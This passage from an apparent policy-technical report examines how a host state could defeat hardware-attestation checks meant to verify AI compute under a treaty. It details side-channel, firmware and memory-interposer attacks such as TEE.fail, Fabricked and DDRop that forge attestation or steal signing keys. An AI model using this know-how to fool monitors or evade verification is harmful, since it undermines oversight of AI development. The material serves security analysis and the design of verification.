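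### How vendors renew trust after a patch

A patch does not disable a stolen attestation key, so vendors tie attestation keys to a security version number, which they raise when they repair a serious flaw. As on the H100, an update changes the key that the chip derives from its fused secret. The vendor then issues a certificate for the new key. Intel calls this process TCB recovery. The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for the TEE to be secure.

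One way to derive such keys is a chain of hashes:

S(v − 1) = Hash(S(v))

Here S(v) is the secret for version v. A protected early stage of start-up computes it from the fused secret and passes it to the firmware. Version 5 can hash its own secret to get version 4's and so read data that version 4 encrypted, but version 4 cannot reverse the hash to get version 5's secret.

If the host state steals an attestation key from a CPU running version 4, that key becomes useless once the verifier requires version 5, and the state cannot use it to compute the version 5 key. The verifier does not need to know which of the site's 5,000 CPUs the state attacked, because it rejects all the old keys. The same check catches a machine that the state has rolled back to version 4, as long as the version number in the report is genuine.

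Recovery fails once the attacker has the fused secret itself, or if the new version contains another exploitable flaw, as happened several times with SGX.

### Intel TDX and what TDXRay recovered

Intel designed TDX with some of these attacks in mind. The host cannot edit the tables that control a confidential VM's pages, and if it reads the VM's memory it gets only zeros. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes ways around both restrictions. Intel gives the hypervisor a command for temporarily blocking pages, which it needs for tasks such as moving a VM to another server. A hostile hypervisor can block a whole region and unblock one page at a time to learn which pages the VM uses. The time a forbidden read takes also shows whether the VM had that line of memory in its cache.

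The researchers used these signals to read what users typed into a language model. A tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in a table, and the entries it visits reveal the pieces. Finding the table's entries in the VM's memory took about six hours with Llama 3.2. After that, the host needed to observe each prompt only once. In a test with 500 questions per model, the recovered text was on average 91.5 percent similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3. It matched exactly for 287 questions with Llama and 316 with Gemma. In another test, with invented personal profiles, the host recovered complete credit-card details from 79.2 percent of prompts to Llama and 93.6 percent of those to Gemma.

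The tests used small models running entirely on a CPU, but a GPU's confidential mode would not stop the attack, because tokenizers usually run on the CPU even when a GPU does the rest of the work. Hornetz and colleagues tested three Xeon processors, each from a different generation, and all were vulnerable.

Intel's security announcement, *TDXRay* (2026), says that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following the company's guidance on side channels, and announces no patch. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) states that the techniques are already known and fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Both companies thus leave the defence to whoever writes the program in the VM. Hornetz and colleagues built a lookup table whose access pattern does not depend on the text. It was 52 to 369 times slower than an ordinary table, but a lookup still took only microseconds.

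TDXRay does not forge reports, and a treaty verifier has little reason to care whether the host state can read prompts on its own machines. It would care if the same method exposed the session keys that protect the approved VM's commands to the GPU, because a host that obtained them might be able to issue its own commands. Nobody has shown this. Hornetz and colleagues attacked an encryption routine as a benchmark, but OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, disables that routine by default because it is known to leak. A verifier that reviews the VM's code should still check how it handles keys as well as whether it can train a model.

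Intel's record of repairs to TDX is mixed. Intel added a defence against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a VM after every instruction to observe it. In *TDXploit*, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) predicted the defence's behaviour and single-stepped VMs with more than 99.99 percent accuracy, which was better than without the defence. According to Hornetz and colleagues, each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, a delay that a program could notice, and Intel has announced plans for a fix.

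### Fabricked and Mior: genuine signatures on false measurements

On AMD processors, researchers have gone further and forged attestation reports. SEV-SNP uses a Reverse Map Table to record each memory page's owner and access permissions. Encryption hides a VM's data from the hypervisor, and the table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it. The Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small processor inside the chip, fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts and also signs attestation reports.

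The PSP's writes travel to main memory over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. The BIOS configures some of the routes, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS, so the PSP has to check that configuration.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that the PSP did not check whether the BIOS had locked the routes. They modified a BIOS to leave the routes unlocked, then diverted the PSP's writes while it was setting up the table. The writes never reached memory, but start-up finished normally, leaving the hypervisor in control of the table.

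The researchers then started a harmless VM and saved its encrypted measurement. They started a different VM and replaced its measurement with the saved one. The PSP put a genuine signature on a report that described the harmless VM. The attack worked every time and didn't require a leaked key.

They also switched on debug mode in a VM that had already passed attestation, which let the hypervisor read and change the VM's memory. Over 1,006 trials, this took two attempts on average and less than two milliseconds. The VM could not detect the failed attempts.

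Either result would defeat the checks at the declared site. The host state could run a training program in a VM whose reports contained the hash of the approved inference image. It could also start the approved image unmodified, then alter the program that hashes the weights.

Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the company released fixes for its server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the flaw in April 2026. The researchers had tested only a chip from the newest generation, Zen 5, but AMD also issued updates for the two generations before it. For each processor line, the bulletin lists the minimum version that a verifier should require in an attestation report.

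A verifier that followed this advice was still exposed to Mior, a separate flaw that Fabricked's fix did not address. *Mior* (2026) describes sending the PSP's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, which was a graphics card in the tests. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers believe that the PSP reads back what it has written, and the card could return the expected values while part of the real table stayed empty. The team enabled debug mode in all 1,000 attempts and, in a second test, gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one.

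The same article covers Skyfall, a speculative-execution attack by a different team. A hypervisor lets the processor cache part of a VM's saved state, makes the VM fail to start, and then reads what remains. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM that it had modified to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of flaws.

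| Attack | What the host gains | Repair, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TDXRay (Intel TDX) | Memory access patterns, and from them prompts | No patch announced; depends on the software in the VM |
| Fabricked (AMD SEV-SNP) | False measurements, access to VM memory | Server fixes released in November and December 2025 |
| Skyfall (AMD SEV-SNP) | Register contents, including keys | Microcode dated August 2026; firmware for server makers planned for November |
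| Mior (AMD SEV-SNP) | False measurements, access to VM memory | SEV firmware dated August 2026; firmware for server makers planned for December |

More flaws of this kind are likely. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes another, BreakFAST, which redirects the PSP's writes to components inside the chip. It argues that the fabric's configuration has too many interacting parts to test exhaustively. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another hypervisor-controlled setting that can make the PSP copy outdated data from memory.

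Intel's processors have a comparable internal network, but Schlüter and colleagues could not study it because Intel does not document how the network's configuration is checked. Google had reviewed it earlier and found no weakness, but also complained about the lack of documentation. The lack of a published equivalent attack on Intel is therefore only weak evidence that TDX is safer.

### What a host state could do with such attacks

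Most of these attacks don't require a laboratory. Mior requires an added card, but a server full of GPUs already has many devices attached. Once a few engineers have developed an attack, the state can copy the software to every CPU of the same model, so Fabricked and Mior are model-wide breaks. They leave no opened packages or cut wires for an inspector to find, and the state could reinstall the normal BIOS before a visit.

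Some manufacturers build motherboards that start only with firmware the manufacturer has signed. Schlüter and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP does not rely on this protection, and that large cloud providers often have their own boards. A host state could order boards without the protection.

The verifier's best defence is to set the minimum versions itself and reject every report that shows an older one. That would now stop Fabricked, and it should stop Mior once AMD's remaining firmware reaches the site. This defence cannot help against flaws that have no fix yet. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws in November 2026, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

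A state would also have no reason to report a flaw that its own researchers found. AMD's Zen 5 server processors went on sale in October 2024, more than a year before the fix for Fabricked. Anyone who discovered the flaw during that time could have forged attestation reports from fully updated machines. Even ordinary disclosure may favour the host. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers, who may be the attackers, must learn of a flaw before their customers in order to install the patch. Under a treaty, the site's operator could receive that warning before the verifier.

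When such a flaw becomes public, the verifier also has to reconsider the reports it accepted earlier. A report forged with Fabricked carries a valid signature and the expected hash, so the verifier can't tell it from a genuine one by its contents. Requiring the new version protects later reports, but the verifier would need other evidence, such as power records or inspections, to learn what the site was doing before the patch.

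## Reading encrypted memory traffic to steal attestation keys

AMD could fix Fabricked with new firmware. An attack on the wires between a processor and its memory is harder to fix, because it exploits circuits that updates can't change. A server's main memory sits on removable modules, and anyone who has the machine can put an interposer, a circuit board that observes or alters the traffic, between a module and its slot. A passive interposer only records traffic, and the processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it out, so the recording contains only ciphertext. In 2025 researchers nevertheless used such recordings to extract the keys that Intel's quotes depend on, even on fully updated servers.

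### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with AES, a standard cipher that takes a secret key and a block of 16 bytes and returns 16 bytes that look random. On its own, AES would turn equal blocks into equal ciphertext everywhere in memory. The processors therefore use it in a mode called XTS, which mixes in the block's address:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the original data, C is the ciphertext, and E is AES encryption under the secret key. The symbol ⊕ means bitwise XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bit strings differ. T is the tweak, a value the processor computes from the block's physical address with a second secret key.

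A four-bit example shows the effect. Suppose the data is 0101 and the tweak at its address is 0011. Combining them gives 0110. If the cipher turns 0110 into 1011, combining that with the tweak again gives the ciphertext 1000. At another address, where the tweak is 1001, the same data enters the cipher as 1100. If the cipher turns 1100 into 0100, the ciphertext there is 1101. An observer who sees these two ciphertexts can't tell that the data is the same.

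The formula does not depend on time, though. If the program overwrites the first address and later writes 0101 there again, the bus carries 1000 again, as long as the processor still has the same keys. This is called deterministic encryption. The published XTS standard is for storage devices, where this weakness matters less because a thief with a stolen disk has only one version of each block, while an interposer records every version that crosses the bus.

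The observer can recover data without breaking AES. If a program keeps a yes-or-no answer alone in one block, only two ciphertexts ever appear at that address, so the observer sees each time the answer changes. Once the observer learns what one of the ciphertexts means, they know every answer.

If the secret has more possible values, the observer can build a dictionary by having known values written to the address and recording the ciphertext of each, then look up later ciphertexts in it. *From WireTap to TEE.fail*, a technical analysis from a digital-asset security company, explains that all SGX enclaves on a machine share one memory key, so the host can write the known values from its own enclave. The dictionary needs to cover only the values the secret could take, because one covering every possible 16-byte block would be impossibly large.

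Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, did not have this weakness, because its tweak changed on every write (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). But that version protected only a few hundred megabytes, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change in design to Intel's wish to protect up to a terabyte on servers. A tweak that changes on every write needs a stored counter. An 8-byte counter for every 64-byte line would take up an eighth as much space as the data, and many memory reads would need a second read to fetch the counter. That overhead is tolerable for a few hundred megabytes, but on a server it would apply to every protected gigabyte.

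### How one leaked number reveals the signing key

Intel's attestation keys sign with ECDSA, a signature method based on the elliptic-curve multiplication described earlier. The device holds a secret key d. For each signature it picks a fresh random number k, multiplies a fixed point on the curve by k, and derives a number r from the result. It then computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here h is the hash of the report and n is a fixed public number of about 78 digits. "Mod n" means the remainder after division by n, and k⁻¹ is the number whose product with k leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The signature is the pair (r, s).

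Anyone who sees a signed report knows r, s, h and n. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d, and every possible k would give a different d. If k leaks, the equation can be turned round:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod n

In this example, n = 19 and the secret key is d = 13. The device signs a report whose hash is h = 5. It picks k = 10, which gives r = 7 on a suitably small curve. The inverse k⁻¹ is 2, because 10 × 2 = 20 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 19. The device then computes 2 × (5 + 7 × 13) = 192, which leaves a remainder of 2, so s = 2 and it sends out the signature (7, 2).

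Suppose the host state learns that k was 10. It computes ks − h = 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. The inverse of 7 is 11, because 7 × 11 = 77 leaves a remainder of 1. Then 11 × 15 = 165, which leaves a remainder of 13, the secret key. With numbers this small, the state could have tried all 18 possible keys, but it can't do that with a 78-digit n, so it needs to learn k.

The device discards k after one signature but keeps d for as long as its certificate is valid, so one leaked k is enough to forge reports from then on. The host state can also request a signature from its own machine whenever its recording equipment is ready.

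He considers k a much more practical target than d. The key d is used in one short calculation, while the multiplication by k takes many steps and leaves intermediate results in memory. Intel's cryptographic library splits k into digits between −16 and 16. For each digit, it selects the matching multiple of the fixed point from a table and adds it to a running total. A digit can take only 33 values, so only 33 points can be selected at that stage, and anyone can compute them all in advance.

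The attacker records the ciphertext that the processor produces for each of the 33 points at the relevant address. It then observes a real signing operation, looks up the ciphertext that appears for each digit, and assembles k from the roughly fifty digits.

### Why constant-time code does not help

Intel's library already used constant-time code, the defence described earlier against page-fault and cache attacks, so it accessed memory in the same order for every k.

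Constant-time code does not disguise the data it processes. A program that adds a point for every digit, including zero, must still add the right point, so different digits put different bytes in memory. Deterministic memory encryption hides the values of those bytes, but an attacker can still tell when they match bytes recorded earlier. It therefore protects them less than programmers could reasonably have expected.

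An earlier attack on the memory bus used the addresses that an SGX processor requests, which it sends unencrypted. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) recorded these addresses and used their pattern to recover confidential data from a spelling checker and from a program that caches data for websites. Code with a fixed access pattern should resist that attack, since its addresses don't depend on the secret data, but it doesn't protect against an observer who compares the encrypted data.

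Vendors have also tried to keep the ciphertext away from the host. TDX returns zeros when the hypervisor reads a confidential VM's memory. AMD added a feature called ciphertext hiding to its newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation, after researchers extracted keys using ciphertext read by a malicious hypervisor. Both measures control only what software can read through the processor, so they don't stop an interposer, which reads traffic directly from the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues confirmed this on a Zen 5 machine with ciphertext hiding, where they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code while it ran inside a confidential VM.

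### WireTap and TEE.fail

In September 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack on servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two kinds now common in data centers. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers put a passive interposer in one such server and extracted its SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. Intel's attestation service had rated the server as fully trusted. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand.

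TEE.fail followed in October 2025, from largely the same team, and extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory and to confidential VMs. Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000, and they note that earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. That estimate had supported a frequent argument by operators of TEE-based services that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory. TEE.fail needed neither, and the researchers describe it as within reach of computer hobbyists.

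| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Reported time | Within 45 minutes | About three minutes, according to a press report |
| Key recovered | The key that signs quotes | On Intel, the key that certifies quote-signing keys; on AMD, signing keys of a program inside the VM |

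The three-minute figure comes from *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), which doesn't say whether it includes the time taken to fit the device. Chuang and colleagues' conference summary reports that a single signing operation was enough, but gives no duration. The difference between three minutes and 45 minutes could decide whether the attack is possible for a thief in somebody else's data center, but it matters little to a host state, which can take the server out of its rack and keep it for a month.

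The attack also requires control of the operating system, which the state would have. The interposer captures only part of the server's memory traffic, so the researchers used the operating system to route the relevant data through it and to halt the enclave at the right moments. Guards and locked doors normally separate the people who could touch the memory from those who could rewrite the system software, but at the declared site both groups work for the host state.

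#### A key one step higher in the chain

WireTap recovered the attestation key, which Intel's quoting enclave uses to sign quotes. TEE.fail recovered a more powerful key, the processor's own provisioning certification key (PCK), which Intel's provisioning certification enclave uses to certify the attestation key.

With the PCK, the researchers could generate attestation keys on any computer and certify them as if they had come from Intel's quoting enclave. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report without a TEE. SGX and TDX both depend on the provisioning enclave, so one stolen key worked for both. The PCK came from a machine with the status UpToDate, Intel's highest trust level, which means the processor has every security fix Intel requires. According to Chuang and colleagues, nobody had previously extracted an attestation key from a TDX system with that status.

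The minimum-version rule that protects a verifier against Fabricked therefore does not work here. Forged quotes would pass even if the verifier required the latest microcode, the latest firmware and an UpToDate result. Intel can raise the security version number and issue new keys, as it did after earlier SGX attacks. But as long as the signing code and the memory encryption stay the same, the host state can repeat the recording and extract the new key too.

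At the declared site, a host state with the PCK of an Intel server can forge the quote used to verify the model weights. The forged quote would contain the hashes of the approved VM image and the declared weights, while the real server trains another model.

TEE.fail does not extract the GPU's own attestation key, because an H100's memory is inside the chip's package, with no slot for an interposer. The GPU's key could still protect the verifier if the GPU's reports were securely tied to the CPU's, but Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer. They did this with dstack, a tool for running applications in TDX, and ran a chat interface for a language model without any TEE protection while the attestation checks passed.

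#### Forged evidence in working systems

Several blockchain networks let strangers join with their own machines and rely on attestation to prevent cheating. These networks resemble treaty verification more closely than cloud computing does, because the machine's owner is also the party under suspicion. Researchers tested the attacks on copies of such networks to avoid harming real users.

Crust, a storage network, used SGX to check that participants stored the files they were responsible for. With a modified enclave and an attestation key stolen using WireTap, a participant could fake the proof of storage. A treaty verifier needs the same kind of evidence about what a machine holds and does, and would be fooled in the same way.

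BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month, relies on TDX to stop its operators from exploiting transactions they can see in advance. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator with a forged attestation quote could join, read confidential transactions and trade ahead of them without detection.

Chuang and colleagues deliberately avoided using the PCK when they attacked Secret Network, whose master secret Genkin and Garman had earlier extracted through a flaw in Intel's processors. Chuang's team used the interposer to take a private key directly from the application's own enclave, then used it to obtain the network's master key. Even if Intel made its two attestation enclaves immune, other programs would still be exposed. At the declared site, the keys at risk would include any that the approved VM uses to sign its own records or communicate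 with the GPU.

#### What differs on AMD

On AMD's processors, TEE.fail extracted keys that belonged to software in the VM, not the key that signs attestation reports. Sakurai points out that Intel's SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where the bus exposes them, whereas in SEV-SNP the Platform Security Processor inside the chip signs the reports. This difference probably explains why TEE.fail did not extract AMD's signing key.

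A verifier worried only about passive interposers would therefore do better with AMD servers than with Intel ones. The advantage is limited because a host could still steal a signing key from the approved program and use it to sign false records outside the VM. Fabricked and Mior also produced false AMD reports without stealing any key, so the better choice depends on which attacks the verifier can rule out by other means.

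#### Traces left for an inspector

Once the attacker has the key, it no longer needs the interposer and can put the memory module back in its slot. Manufacturers design these modules for easy replacement, so removing one need not leave a mark. Goodin reports that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, which would help a dishonest technician in a guarded building. A host state would not need portable equipment, since it could use a whole room and clear it before the inspectors arrive.

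Each machine has its own PCK, and Intel's certificate ties that key to an identifier of the machine, so a quote forged with a stolen key carries the identifier of the machine the key came from. If the verifier has a list of the declared machines, the host state can't use one stolen key to forge quotes for all of them. It has to extract the key from each server it wants to misreport, though the same method works on every machine of that model.

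### The vendors' replies

Intel acknowledges in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the method works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and on the later Xeon 6, but it still considers such attacks out of scope, as it did after the first attack. AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

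Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors, so Intel could not have fixed the encryption that way. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that stronger memory protection would considerably raise the total cost of owning a server, and that the company is still looking for a better balance between protection and cost. Sakurai judges that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. Such a fix would protect only new processors, and the 5,000 CPUs at the declared site would keep the flaw until somebody replaced them.

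NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with trust controls such as those of Intel TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. These give a treaty verifier little assurance against physical attacks, because Intel excludes such attacks from TDX's guarantees and the host state runs the physical controls.

Sources disagree about whether the researchers broke anything the vendors had promised. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, states that the design assumes whoever houses the hardware will not attack it physically, even though it does not trust the same company to operate the hypervisor. On that reading, TEE.fail confirms that the vendors were right to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

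The vendors' technical documents support the first view, but their marketing has often encouraged the second. Goodin found that NVIDIA claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that more than a dozen other organisations made similarly confusing, misleading or false statements. A treaty negotiator who trusted such a statement would be relying on a guarantee that the manufacturer's own engineers disclaim. Even commercial customers of a reputable cloud provider are not entirely safe because, as Goodin points out, a government could order the provider to carry out the attack on its own servers.

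### Software countermeasures and what they cost

Software can work around deterministic encryption by making sure the data it writes never repeats. The researchers propose filling half of every 16-byte block with a counter that starts at a random value and using the other half for data. If the counter changes at every write, storing the same digit twice puts two unrelated ciphertexts on the bus, so a dictionary of 33 entries no longer helps the attacker.

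Protected data then takes up twice the space. That would be prohibitive for a terabyte database, but a treaty verifier doesn't need to hide the weights from the state that owns them. The approved VM would have to protect only its keys and the numbers it computes from them, which take up very little memory. Most of the effort would be programming, because the protection has to cover every place where the program puts a secret, including temporary copies the programmer didn't explicitly request.

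The verifier can require this of the approved image, but it can't rewrite the enclaves that hold Intel's attestation keys. Because those enclaves are software, Intel could in principle publish hardened versions without changing the encryption engine, then raise the security version so that keys stolen from the old ones stop working. This would close the route that TEE.fail used to obtain the PCK. Intel's announcement mentions no such plan.

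SecurityWeek lists three other proposals from the WireTap researchers:

- **Encrypting the signature inside the quote.** To solve the equation for d, an attacker needs s as well as k. Intel's earlier attestation system for PCs did encrypt its quotes. The cost is that only someone with the decryption key can check a quote, which would be awkward for a public blockchain but hardly matters when one inspectorate does all the checking.
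- **Requiring a faster memory bus.** Cheap second-hand equipment could not keep up. A state could simply buy better equipment, and even at the old estimate of $170,000 the cost would be negligible next to that of 20,000 accelerators.
- **Supplying all enclaves with a master key from one specially protected system.** This would concentrate the physical protection in one place. Under a treaty, that system would have to be somewhere the host state could not open it, and the state would have to accept its own servers' dependence on it.

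The first of these looks the most useful for a treaty, though it protects only the signing key. An attacker could still use the interposer to take other secrets from memory, as the researchers did with Secret Network.

Companies that use TEEs have mostly responded by controlling which machines they trust. Secret Network stopped admitting new machines and kept a list of known ones, and Chuang and colleagues report that other services are adopting such lists or checking that a machine is in a reputable data center. Sakurai proposes that the organisation that looks after a machine sign a certificate for its processor, which a verifier would check along with the attestation report. The proposal explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, but at the declared site that organisation is the host state.

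## Altering memory traffic to forge attestation

The interposers in WireTap and TEE.fail only recorded traffic. An interposer that alters traffic can make a genuine processor sign a false measurement, as Fabricked and Mior did, so the host state does not need to extract a key. This attack works because server processors stopped offering a guarantee against it years ago.

### Old data that decrypts correctly

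Integrity means that data read from a memory address is what the processor wrote there, and freshness means that it is also the latest version written. Encryption alone provides neither. If an attacker alters a block of ciphertext, the processor decrypts it into random-looking bytes and continues running.

A processor can detect altered data in memory by storing an authentication tag with the data. It computes this short value from the data, its address and a secret key, and checks it at every read. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid tag for altered data. Intel offers such tags as an option in its server processors. According to *TME-Box* (2024), each tag covers one 64-byte line of memory, and if a tag doesn't match, the processor returns a fixed pattern or raises an error.

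Tags do not provide freshness. Suppose the approved VM at the declared site keeps a running total of the operations its accelerators have performed and reports it to the verifier each month.

1. On Monday the program writes a total of 100. The processor encrypts it and stores the ciphertext with its tag.
2. On Tuesday the program writes 200 to the same address, but the host state's interposer stops that write from reaching the memory module.

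The next time the processor fetches the total from memory, it gets Monday's ciphertext, which decrypts to 100. The tag matches because the processor did write that data at that address. The program continues counting from 100 and eventually signs a total that omits Tuesday's work. The host state can do this without breaking the encryption or knowing the total.

### The tree of counters and its cost

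Intel's first version of SGX, the one for personal computers, would have detected this replay of old data. It kept a counter for every line of memory, increased it at each write, and included it in the line's tag. Because the counters were also in main memory, an attacker could have restored an old counter along with the old data. SGX therefore protected the counters with a tree of further counters whose root never left the processor.

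In a small version with 64 lines, the 64 counters sit in memory in eight groups of eight. Each group has a tag and a group counter, and the group counters stay inside the chip. When the program writes to line 3, that line's counter goes from 6 to 7 and its group counter from 41 to 42. If the host state then restores the old line, its old tag and the old group of counters with its tag, the check fails because the processor computed that group tag with 41 but now checks it with 42.

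The tree takes up memory and slows reads. *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms* (2019) reports that programs could use only 93.5 of the 128 megabytes that SGX reserved. The other 27 percent held tags, counters and other bookkeeping data. When the processor read a line, it might also have to fetch the counters above it in the tree, level by level, which used memory bandwidth and slowed programs that relied heavily on protected memory.

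In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first published in 2021), Johnson, Makaram and colleagues explain why Intel did not extend SGX's integrity tree to servers. Each added level multiplies the amount of memory the tree can protect by eight, while storing more counters inside the chip increases it only in proportion to the storage.

Early SGX chips protected 128 megabytes of memory, and *SecScale* (2024) gives a range of up to 256 megabytes. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) puts the server version at 512 gigabytes per processor, or a terabyte in a two-processor server. The increase from 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes is a factor of 4,096, or 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, so the tree would have needed four more levels, and a read that found none of the counters in a cache would have needed four more fetches. If bookkeeping had kept its 27 percent share, it would have taken about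 138 of the 512 gigabytes.

Intel dropped the integrity tree from the server version but kept the encryption. In a table comparing the two designs, Johnson and colleagues state that the server version protects integrity and prevents replay against software attackers, but not against attackers who tamper with the hardware.

To keep software out, Intel had to prevent aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. If one address belongs to an enclave and the host can use the other, the host can get around the rules that protect the first. The processor uses a spare bit in each line of memory to mark whether protected software wrote it, and trusted firmware checks for aliases within the protected region when the machine starts. Johnson and colleagues note that no hardware could detect aliases within that region while the machine was running.

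### BadRAM: a memory module that misreports its size

AMD's SEV-SNP also lacks an integrity tree. It relies on the Reverse Map Table to keep the hypervisor from overwriting a VM's memory, and this protection works only if each address maps to a different memory location.

*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) broke this assumption with false data about the size of a memory module. Every module has a small configuration chip that tells the BIOS how large the module is. According to heise online's article *BadRAM*, this chip technology is about thirty years old and manufacturers often implement it insecurely. If a module reports more memory than it has, the processor assigns extra addresses, called aliases, that point to memory already in use. The Reverse Map Table protects the VM's real address but not the alias.

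The host can use the alias to save a piece of the VM's encrypted memory and restore it later. The researchers did this with the launch measurement, the hash that records what a VM contained when it started. They restored the encrypted measurement of an approved VM after starting a different VM, and the processor signed a report that described the approved one. The old measurement still decrypted correctly because the memory encryption did not ensure that data was current, but the attacker needed an alias to exploit this.

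Intel's TDX and server SGX resisted BadRAM. *Rogue Memory*, which describes the attack, attributes this to the alias check at start-up and the extra data stored with each line of memory. AMD released firmware with a similar alias check, and a verifier that requires this firmware can treat BadRAM as fixed.

### Battering RAM: a device that waits until the check is over

A check at start-up cannot detect an alias that appears later. Battering RAM, published in autumn 2025 by a team that included several of the BadRAM researchers, used an interposer for DDR4 memory. The interposer passed signals through unchanged while the machine started. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers could then switch it to redirect protected addresses to locations they controlled. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, says the device costs under 50 euros.

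Altering memory traffic reopened the BadRAM attacks, including the false launch measurement, on AMD machines that had the firmware fix. The consequences were worse on Intel's server SGX, where enclaves share one memory key. The researchers could therefore use their own enclave to read and change the contents of others, which could expose Intel's attestation keys.

A device that redirects memory could in principle also fool the program that hashes the model weights, though nobody has demonstrated this. The device would supply the declared weights when the program hashes them and different weights when the program sends them to the GPU. The signed report would then contain a correct hash of a model that the site doesn't use.

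As with TEE.fail, both vendors considered Battering RAM out of scope, and the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw, SecurityWeek reports. Intel added that a form of memory encryption in some Xeon processors offers additional protection. The attack also had limited reach among AI servers, because every Intel processor with TDX uses the newer DDR5 memory, whose different command format makes address redirection impractical.

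### DDRop: writes that disappear

This advantage of DDR5 lasted about a year. In September 2026, *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, presented an interposer that suppresses writes without changing addresses. It makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and keeps the error message from reaching the processor. The earlier value stays in memory, and the processor later reads it as if it were the new one, as in the example of the running total.

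The parts for one DDRop interposer cost $159, excluding labour and development. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. The attacker needs brief physical access once to install the device and does the rest in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that ways to get this access include dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government compulsion. A host state can install the device on its own servers without using any of these routes.

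DDRop also runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the bus, which made them easier to notice. Requiring a faster bus, as WireTap proposed, would therefore do little against DDRop.

#### From a dropped write to any address

TDX keeps a set of page tables for each confidential VM. They translate the VM's addresses into physical memory addresses. The tables are stored encrypted in main memory, and only the TDX module, which is trusted Intel firmware, is allowed to write to them.

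When the hypervisor supplies memory for a new table, the TDX module first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the memory keeps its previous contents. The attacker has prepared those contents to decrypt into table entries they chose. The attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address in the machine, including records that only the TDX module should be able to access. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

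#### What the two integrity modes prevent

The attacker's next options depend on which of TDX's two integrity modes the machine uses. In the default mode, logical integrity, the processor marks each line of memory to show whether it belongs to TDX. The mark keeps ordinary software out, but it is the same for every confidential VM. The stronger, optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds an authentication tag to each line, computed with the key that encrypts the line.

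Suppose the host state runs its own VM on the same server as the verifier's approved VM, and the two VMs have different keys. In the default mode, the host's VM can overwrite part of the TDX module's control record for the approved VM. The processor accepts the line because its mark is correct. The line decrypts into noise because it was encrypted with the wrong key, but random data sets the control record's debug flag half the time. Once the flag is set, the hypervisor can copy the approved VM's memory in readable form and then restore the original ciphertext. The approved VM keeps running, and its attestation reports look the same as before.

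Cryptographic integrity stops this attack because a tag computed with the host VM's key doesn't match when the processor checks the line with the approved VM's key.

But the host state can leave the approved VM alone and change the record of its own VM. The TDX module encrypts that record with the same key as the VM itself, so anything that VM writes there decrypts correctly and carries a valid tag, in either mode. Normally, only the page tables keep a VM from accessing its own record, and the attacker has already corrupted those. The tags don't protect the page tables from DDRop either, because the old contents still match their old tag.

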